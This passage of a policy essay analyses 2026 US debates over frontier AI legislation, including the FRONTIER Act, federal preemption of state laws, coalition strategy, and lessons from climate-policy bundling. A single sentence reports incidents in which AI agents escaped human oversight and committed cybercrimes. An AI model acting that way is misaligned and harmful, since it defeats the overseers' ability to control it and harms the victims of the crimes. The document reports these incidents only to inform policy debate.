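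The consumer group Public Knowledge had objected to the preemption in the June draft but endorsed the narrower bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It did so after the sponsors stopped threatening laws it cared about, though they added no clause for it. The office's announcement quoted supporters of the bill, none of whom were union leaders.

Even some supporters wanted changes to the preemption clause. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, asked that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, companies could have faced weaker rules during the 180 days officials would have had to write the minimum standards for safety plans.

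### A joint demand on frontier safety

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate with their minimum terms for a federal law on frontier AI. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), made three main demands:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent experts should evaluate advanced models, and companies should not be able to refuse.
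- Federal law should set a strong floor and leave states free to add further rules.

The signatories included Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. They also included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which mostly work on other problems. All of them signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

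None of the consumer or family groups made its own cause a condition of support. They said additional safety rules for children's chatbots also deserved Congress's attention, but left them out of the minimum terms. As with SB 1047, a broad coalition backed a narrow demand, an arrangement that resembles the incompletely theorised agreements Stix and Maas recommend.

The AFL-CIO, the SEIU and SAG-AFTRA, the unions that could bring the most members to a campaign, did not sign the agreement, and neither did the Algorithmic Justice League. Fewer groups signed it than the June letter, which had more than 130 signatories, but this doesn't show that support fell, because the organisers may have invited different groups. The signatories did not say what the binding standards should require. One group might want officials to approve every frontier model before release, while another might be satisfied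 with rules on testing.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act met only part of this minimum. Federal officials would set requirements for safety plans, and all but the smaller developers would face independent audits, but states could not add further duties on the subjects the bill covered. Encode and Public Knowledge both welcomed the bill that summer, and in September they asked for more than it offered.

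Recent events had strengthened their position. The signatories cited incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had already used such an escape to argue for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

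On the day of the letter, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Eleven bills carrying other parts of the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor. The Energy and Commerce Committee had not yet held a hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces again for a vote in December, which would have turned the narrow bill back into a broad one.

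### Trahan's change to a floor

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the bill's preemption clause with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal standard would remain in force.

If the federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, for example, California's 15-day limit would no longer apply. Illinois could still require a report within 24 hours when lives were at immediate risk. The comparison would be harder if the federal law required a detailed confidential report and a state required a short public one. A court or agency would have to decide which protected people better, and companies could not be sure of the decision in advance.

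The elections are the most likely reason for the change. Until November, Trahan needed Republicans to bring any bill to the House floor, and they wanted to limit state laws. From January she would need the support of Democratic committee leaders and the groups that had opposed preemption all year. In her essay on the elections, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to provide them.

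She may have to proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The new version is therefore stronger on frontier safety as well as on state powers.

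A federal floor also takes away most of what the industry stood to gain. Under the June draft, companies would have had one set of rules for developing models. With a floor, they would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said at a panel discussion on 1 December that the "real question" was whether the country would have a "harmonized national approach". A floor doesn't provide one unless the federal standard is strong enough that few states want to exceed it.

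Republicans disagree about this. Fiefia, who was on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also objected to a three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Sponsors could try to win over Republicans like him by promising to protect state powers, but those who mainly want uniform rules would still have little reason to vote for the bill.

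### Counting votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House by themselves, but not in the Senate if Republicans insist on 60 votes. President Trump can also veto it. This is how many Republicans would have to vote for a bill that every Democrat supported:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
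| **Pass the House** | 218 | None |
| **End debate in the Senate** | 60 | 4 |
| **Override a veto in the House** | 290 | 31 |
| **Override a veto in the Senate** | 67 | 11 |

Four Republican senators are not many to win over, since some already support binding rules on AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, has a bill with Democrat Chris Murphy on liability for cyberattacks by AI agents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto would be much harder. Trump has preferred voluntary measures, including an accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with him in September. Senator Bernie Sanders still thinks Trump might be persuaded, because he "changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

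Democrats have many competing proposals. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut down their systems and the government to be able to order them to do so. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in the House and proposes federal safety standards, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Groups that opposed preemption together could easily split over whether to support a ban, a testing law or the FRONTIER Act.

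Congressional procedure could cause further delay. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. A broad AI bill would give more committee leaders a claim to review it.

The parties have also shown signs of cooperation. More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicted that Democrats would get some help from sceptical Republicans but would still struggle. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers expected only some federal movement.

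The states are likely to pass more laws in the meantime. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. This makes state powers more valuable to safety advocates and their partners, and makes it easier for them to wait for Congress. It also gives the industry a stronger reason to want uniform national rules, so companies may offer more in exchange for preemption in 2027 than they did in 2026.

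### Leicht's forecasts and the rival strategies

Events have settled only some of the forecasts Leicht made in October 2025 and January 2026.

| Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Groups that united against the moratorium split over what to enact** | Partly right: 20 groups agreed on minimum terms, but the large unions did not sign and there is no agreed bill |
| **Partners let safety clauses go in the final bargaining** | Untested, because no broad federal AI bill got that far |
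| **Industry money removes frontier clauses from popular bills** | Untested: the draft's authors moved the frontier rules to their own bill, which has not had a vote |
| **Frontier rules become harder to pass after the midterms** | Unclear: the proposed rules are stronger, but the bill may lose its main Republican sponsor |
| **Congress does little on AI before the midterms, then has a brief chance to act** | First part right; the second depends on 2027 |

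The 11 bills that cleared committee in July are a small reason for caution about the untested forecasts. They contained less controversial parts of the June draft and advanced while the frontier rules waited. The sponsors separated them mainly because of committee rules, so the split isn't evidence that the industry paid to have the frontier clauses removed. But the bills' progress so far fits Leicht's general point that popular provisions don't need unpopular ones.

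The alliance has not passed a single federal law on frontier safety, which also counts in Leicht's favour. He had doubted that a coalition built to stop things could easily change direction, and the large unions did not join its one joint proposal. His advice on timing looks weaker, because safety advocates who rejected the June draft were offered narrower preemption seven weeks later and a floor in November. The opposition probably contributed to the first change, since Trahan's office said the sponsors had narrowed the clause in response to feedback. But neither offer has become law, and Leicht could still be right if the new version fails and states can't do enough by themselves.

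Ball's advice to break large bills into pieces has some support, because the frontier rules won more backing from experts when they were on their own than as part of a 269-page draft. The broad preemption he favoured fared much worse, as each reduction in its scope won new supporters. The July bill was closest to the smaller exchange that Shakeel Hashim had proposed in 2025. It may still be hard to pass, because it offered the industry less than the June draft.

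Supporters of an omnibus bill have had little success in Washington. Neither Blackburn's draft nor the June draft became law, though neither really tested Wiblin's idea, because legislators chose the subjects themselves. Supporters can fairly say that a broad alliance gave safety advocates influence over the FRONTIER Act's text that a few small organisations would probably not have had. But safety advocates gained that influence by fighting preemption alongside their allies, which did not require putting everyone's demands in one bill.

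The September letter is the best federal evidence for cooperating issue by issue, because groups with different priorities asked for the same safety rules. A stronger test would be whether the unions support the revised FRONTIER Act. If it keeps the floor, it will no longer threaten the state protections they fought for in June. But it will contain almost nothing on bargaining, layoffs or workplace surveillance, so the unions may drop their opposition without supporting the bill.

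## Effects on public support, party lines and the safety message

Members of Congress will judge the FRONTIER Act, or any other AI bill, partly by how voters might react. A broader bill could give more voters a reason to support it or to oppose it. Researchers have tested both possibilities on climate policy, where campaigners faced a similar choice several years earlier.

### Adding jobs and housing to climate bills

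In 2019 some Democrats proposed a Green New Deal, which combined cuts in carbon emissions with policies on health care, wages and housing. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested whether such additions increase public support, with a representative sample of 2,476 Americans surveyed that summer. In the main experiment, each participant chose one climate package from each of three pairs. The packages varied at random in their social and economic programmes, carbon tax, cost to households and the government, and sponsors' party, so the researchers could estimate how much each item raised or lowered support for a package.

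Every social and economic programme they tested made a package more popular overall:

| Addition | Change in support, in percentage points | Reaction of Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Job guarantee** | +12 | No clear loss of support |
| **Affordable housing** | +11 | Indifferent |
| **Unionised clean-energy jobs** | +10 | No clear loss of support |
| **$15 minimum wage** | +9 | Indifferent |
| **Free college tuition** | +8 | Support fell |
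| **Government-run health insurance** | +7 | Support fell |
| **Retraining for fossil-fuel workers** | +6 | No clear loss of support |

Free tuition and health insurance raised overall support because Democrats liked them so much. They also raised support more among Black and Hispanic participants than among white participants.

Costs could matter more than any of these additions. A package that raised a household's monthly energy costs by $55 was 21 points less popular than one that raised them by $10. Participants preferred a bill sponsored by both parties to one sponsored only by Democrats, and this preference came entirely from Republicans.

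An important limitation of the experiment is that participants had to pick one package from each pair even if they disliked both. Someone who worries about rent and doesn't care about the climate would tend to choose the package with affordable housing, and the experiment would record that as support for a climate package. That person's vote would count as much as anyone's in a referendum, but they would have no reason to object if Congress kept the housing and dropped the carbon tax.

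A later experiment, reported in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (2024), found no benefit from bundling. In 2021, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues recruited 2,521 American adults, aiming for equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and divided them into five groups. One group rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean-electricity requirement, on their own. The other groups rated the same policies with something added. Ratings ran from 0 for "strongly oppose" to 1 for "strongly support".

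| Policy added | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 0.27 |
| **Economic redistribution, such as higher taxes on high earners** | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| **Better roads, bridges and railways** | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| **Social justice, such as a commission to monitor effects on women and racial minorities** | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| **A pause on new environmental regulations** | −0.08 | 0.13 |

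Only the last two additions had a statistically significant effect on average support. The social-justice policies lowered support among conservatives without raising it among liberals. The pause on regulation was meant to attract conservatives, but it lowered support among liberals without raising it among conservatives. This narrowed the gap between the two sides, but only because the policy's original supporters liked it less. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may react more strongly to the part of a bundle they dislike than to the part they like.

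The two studies' results for economic policies differ, perhaps because participants did different tasks. A liberal who already strongly supports a carbon tax can't rate it higher when union jobs are added, but can still choose a package with those jobs over one without them. Marshall and colleagues also averaged the results for four economic policies, so a popular policy could have hidden the effect of an unpopular one.

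Legislators may have good reasons to bundle policies even if it doesn't increase public support. Marshall and colleagues cite the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which combined large clean energy investments with provisions for oil and gas producers. Its sponsors included the oil and gas provisions to win over moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin. An addition that makes a bill slightly less popular can still be worthwhile if it wins the last vote the bill needs to pass.

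### Why the climate bill of 2009–10 failed

The most ambitious American climate bill before then relied on a deal with business. Its main backer was the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of company heads and large environmental organisations that launched publicly in 2007. The alliance supported cap and trade, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Its leaders needed Republican votes because many Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. They expected their business partners to win over the Republicans, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013).

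The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. That summer, conservative Tea Party protesters confronted Democrats at town hall meetings, and opponents paid for advertising aimed at senators. Republicans who had once favoured cap and trade, including John McCain, withdrew their support. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on the bill because no version could get close to 60 votes.

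In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol compared this failure with the health care reform that the same Congress passed. Environmentalists mostly blamed the recession, or President Obama for not making the bill his priority, but Skocpol found neither explanation adequate. She argued that the alliance had focused on private bargaining while the Republican Party was moving sharply to the right, leaving no moderate Republicans to bargain with. Opponents needed influence inside one party that could block a bill in the Senate, not the support of most of the public.

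She advised climate campaigners to build networks across the country and to offer solutions that ordinary families could understand and did not see as a threat to their finances. Campaigners would still have to compromise with some businesses, while a broader movement would have to put pressure on politicians. Her advice resembles the case for a mass movement on AI, but it doesn't settle whether everyone's demands should go into one bill, since a national network can also campaign for a narrow one.

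Her comparison rests on one success and one failure, and she acknowledges that health care and climate policy differ in many ways. Still, the climate alliance's strategy was much closer to Leicht's deal with industry than to Wiblin's omnibus bill. If safety advocates make such a deal, they should ask which Republican senators the companies can win over. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, but it had little trouble attracting Republican votes in the first place.

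### What carries over to AI

The climate experiments suggest that some additions to an AI bill are less likely to lose public support than others. Clauses on jobs and wages raised support in one study and did no measurable harm in the other, so adding labour's demands may carry fairly little risk of losing voters. Rules against discrimination are closer to the social-justice policies that drove away conservatives. Neither study tested anything like a ban on political deepfakes, which many Republicans might see as censorship.

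Preemption, like the pause on environmental regulation, is a concession to people who want fewer rules. The pause made climate policies less popular without winning over conservatives, and preemption could do the same to a safety bill. But Ball and Leicht wanted to use preemption to win over companies and their allies in Congress, and surveys of ordinary voters can't show whether that would work.

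Bundling is also less necessary for AI than for climate policy. Frontier-safety rules would put most of their costs on a few developers, so they would not raise household bills as a carbon tax would. They also start with more public support. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of likely voters, far more supported a ban on superintelligence than opposed it, which leaves less room for other clauses to increase support. The safety movement's weakness is that few voters rank catastrophic risk as their top concern, and adding a popular labour clause wouldn't change that.

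In an experiment, researchers could show people a frontier AI safety bill either alone or with a labour clause, a rule on political deepfakes or preemption. They could then tell the bill's supporters that negotiators had removed the safety clause and ask whether they still supported the bill. The answers would help test Leicht's forecast that the partners in a broad alliance would give up the safety clause.

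### What voters said about AI in 2026

The building of data centres was the AI issue that most clearly reached voters in the midterm elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, opposed building one in their own community. Most voters also thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed local data centres.

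These questions are about a nearby building and AI's overall effect on society. A voter could answer both without having thought about biological weapons or a model escaping human control.

A survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026 gives a better idea of what people had in mind. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Opponents included 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans. The researchers also asked for reasons in people's own words:

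| Reason for opposition | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| **Damage to the environment, such as heavy use of water** | 28% |
| **Noise and other effects on daily life** | 15% |
| **General distrust of AI or the AI industry** | 13% |
| **Higher utility bills** | 10% |

Only the people who distrusted AI in general gave a reason that might lead them to support rules on frontier models. One of them wanted better regulation and wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Someone worried about water would be satisfied if the company used less water or built elsewhere, but neither change would make the AI models safer.

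Opposition to data centres does produce laws. According to The Conversation, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centre construction, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Limits like these could slow AI development if enough states adopted them, but companies can move their projects to other states or countries. A safety group that campaigned for such limits could also lose the support of unions whose members build data centres.

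### Does a broad alliance make safety a left-wing cause?

Democrats gained more than Republicans from opposition to data centres. Among opponents, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background, though this doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, 2026). Climate Power has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with the other results.

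AI could become a Democratic issue even if safety advocates never join an omnibus bill. President Trump strongly supported building data centres, and Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made opposition to them central to their winning campaigns. Democrats are about to control Congress, so most AI bills that reach a vote will have Democratic sponsors. Bergquist and colleagues found that Republicans disliked climate packages with only Democratic sponsors, so adding a Republican co-sponsor may do more to keep a safety bill bipartisan than leaving out a labour clause.

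The Republican Party is far from united behind the industry. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes a split in Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement between its Silicon Valley supporters and its nationalists. The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel are on one side, and Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson are on the other. The fight over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws brought the split into the open, and conservatives gave several reasons for opposing it:

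- **Children:** Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI. The moratorium would have undone it, and the Texas legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years.
- **State powers:** Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 others endorsed Trump's aim of "American AI dominance" but refused to let Congress take away their power to protect citizens.
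- **Religion:** Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the most blasphemous projects imaginable.

Allen's objection comes closest to the safety movement's, because it is about superintelligence itself. The other objections don't require any concern about frontier models. Paxton still wants Texas to regulate lightly, and a group of Christian ministers who urged the White House in May 2025 to be cautious said they did not want to slow the AI revolution. Safety advocates who ally with conservatives, like those who ally with unions, therefore gain a partner that dislikes the industry but may not want to limit what it builds.

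Some safety advocates still think it is better to look for allies on the right. One of them, writing in *Excerpts on AI*, recommended working with national conservatives because they have influence in Washington and some of their best-known figures already support a pause or a treaty. A conservative ally could be more useful than another progressive one when a bill needs Republican votes. But conservative partners have their own demands, and a party's position can change quickly when its leaders change sides, as the Republican position on cap and trade did.

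Groups from both sides can also campaign together, as long as they ask for something modest. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. But the letter is weak evidence that these groups would support the same law, because asking for a document to be published commits nobody to a rule.

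Whether an alliance looks left-wing depends on who else is in it and what it asks for. The Pro-Human AI Declaration had union signatures and Bannon's support, and it left out election deepfakes. Labour clauses are a smaller risk than disinformation rules, because many Republicans now compete for working-class votes but object to officials deciding which political claims are false. If a bill contained both, its Republican opponents could easily describe all of it as censorship.

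### The super PACs and the New York primary

Companies can also make supporting safety rules politically riskier for politicians of any party. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, according to Woolf. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

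Alex Bores lost the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district despite the $19 million spent in his support. He began as the underdog, so his defeat is weak evidence of what super PACs can do. It is even weaker evidence on the choice between narrow and broad bills. The RAISE Act, which he wrote, was narrow, and the industry attacked him anyway. The result of a Democratic primary also can't show whether Republicans see AI safety as a left-wing cause.

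### Can other harms carry the safety message?

Some safety advocates object to broad campaigns even when such campaigns would win votes. They think only radical measures would reduce the danger substantially, such as barring private individuals from owning more than eight specialised AI chips, or agreeing with China to pause frontier development. Dislike of chatbots or data centres is unlikely to persuade legislators to do either. Legislators would first have to believe that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, that the companies may well succeed, and that nobody knows how to control such systems reliably.

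The safety message is hard to get across. Even people who work at AI companies tend to picture a much better chatbot instead of a system that could automate science and outmanoeuvre its opponents. On this view, a campaigner who spends half a meeting with a senator on election deepfakes makes the senator more likely to leave with the wrong picture.

People who make this objection accept that a broad coalition would make sense if a useful policy were within reach and only needed more supporters. The disagreement is over how much smaller measures achieve. The FRONTIER Act is such a policy if audits and an emergency power to restrict dangerous models would prevent some disasters, and legislators could vote for it without believing that superintelligence is close. But passing a smaller bill would solve little if only a pause would help.

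Climate campaigners had the same disagreement. Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, a reply to Skocpol's analysis, argued that while a partial health reform still helps people, a small carbon tax would no longer do enough after so many years of delay. But a weak law can sometimes make a stronger one easier to pass. Illinois added audits to rules California had already adopted, though neither state has come close to a pause.

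Many people sincerely hold several concerns about AI and can choose which to discuss with each audience. A researcher who worries most about extinction may also think that employers should not fire people by algorithm, and has every right to say so at a union meeting. Some of these concerns, unlike data-centre noise, are also related to the main one. As Transformer noted, job losses and mass surveillance are connected to "gradual disempowerment", the fear that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over their work and their decisions.

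Whether a campaign is honest depends on what it leaves out and whether its claims are true, and there are three cases to keep apart:

- **Emphasis** means talking mostly about one real concern while being open about the others. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that critics of AI worry about both immediate harms and existential threats, then spoke mainly about chatbots that endanger children.
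- **Silence** means leaving out the main concern altogether. After cap and trade failed, consultants advised environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health and foreign oil, and to avoid global warming itself, as Skocpol reported.
- **Insincerity** means making a claim that the speaker doesn't believe. A safety group would be insincere if it told residents that a data centre would empty their reservoir when its own staff thought the water use was trivial.

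Political campaigners often emphasise some concerns over others. This is usually harmless, because anyone who asks can find out what they care about most, but it can mislead if they never mention their main concern. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the public can worry about both AI's immediate harms and its existential risks, but a campaigner may have time to raise only one in a short meeting with a senator.

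Avoiding mention of a problem can win allies quickly, but it leaves them unprepared to defend the policy that matters most. One environmental leader told Skocpol, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it." Viewers of the advertisements against Lori Trahan's June draft likewise learned nothing about why frontier models might need safety rules.

Insincerity is the most dangerous of the three for a movement that relies on its experts' credibility. If a journalist showed that a safety group had exaggerated the harm from a data centre, legislators would have good reason to doubt its claims about biological weapons, which they can't easily check. The group doesn't run this risk when it raises a true concern that it holds less strongly.

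Allies can also contradict the safety message in public. Roger McNamee, a technology investor turned industry critic, told Woolf that he saw no way for language models to cause an existential catastrophe, except through mass unemployment followed by a violent revolution. He thinks companies talk about doom to make their products sound revolutionary. Safety advocates could campaign with him for liability or against preemption, but they would have to dispute his view in public or leave it unchallenged.

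Groups with such disagreements can share an event without sharing a message. At a protest, each group can carry its own banners and explain its own reasons. In February 2026, Joseph Miller announced a joint protest by PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group that works mainly on present harms (Miller 2026, *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*). He found that most people in AI safety liked the idea of a broad protest but had misgivings once they had to work with groups that don't stress existential risk.

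Safety advocates have less control over how a bill is explained. A legislator could support Connecticut's SB 5 for its chatbot rules without hearing why a developer's staff might need to report a catastrophic risk. An omnibus bill is therefore a reasonable way to pass a mild safety clause, but a poor way to prepare legislators for a pause or a ban on dangerous models, which they would have to defend against the industry and justify to voters.
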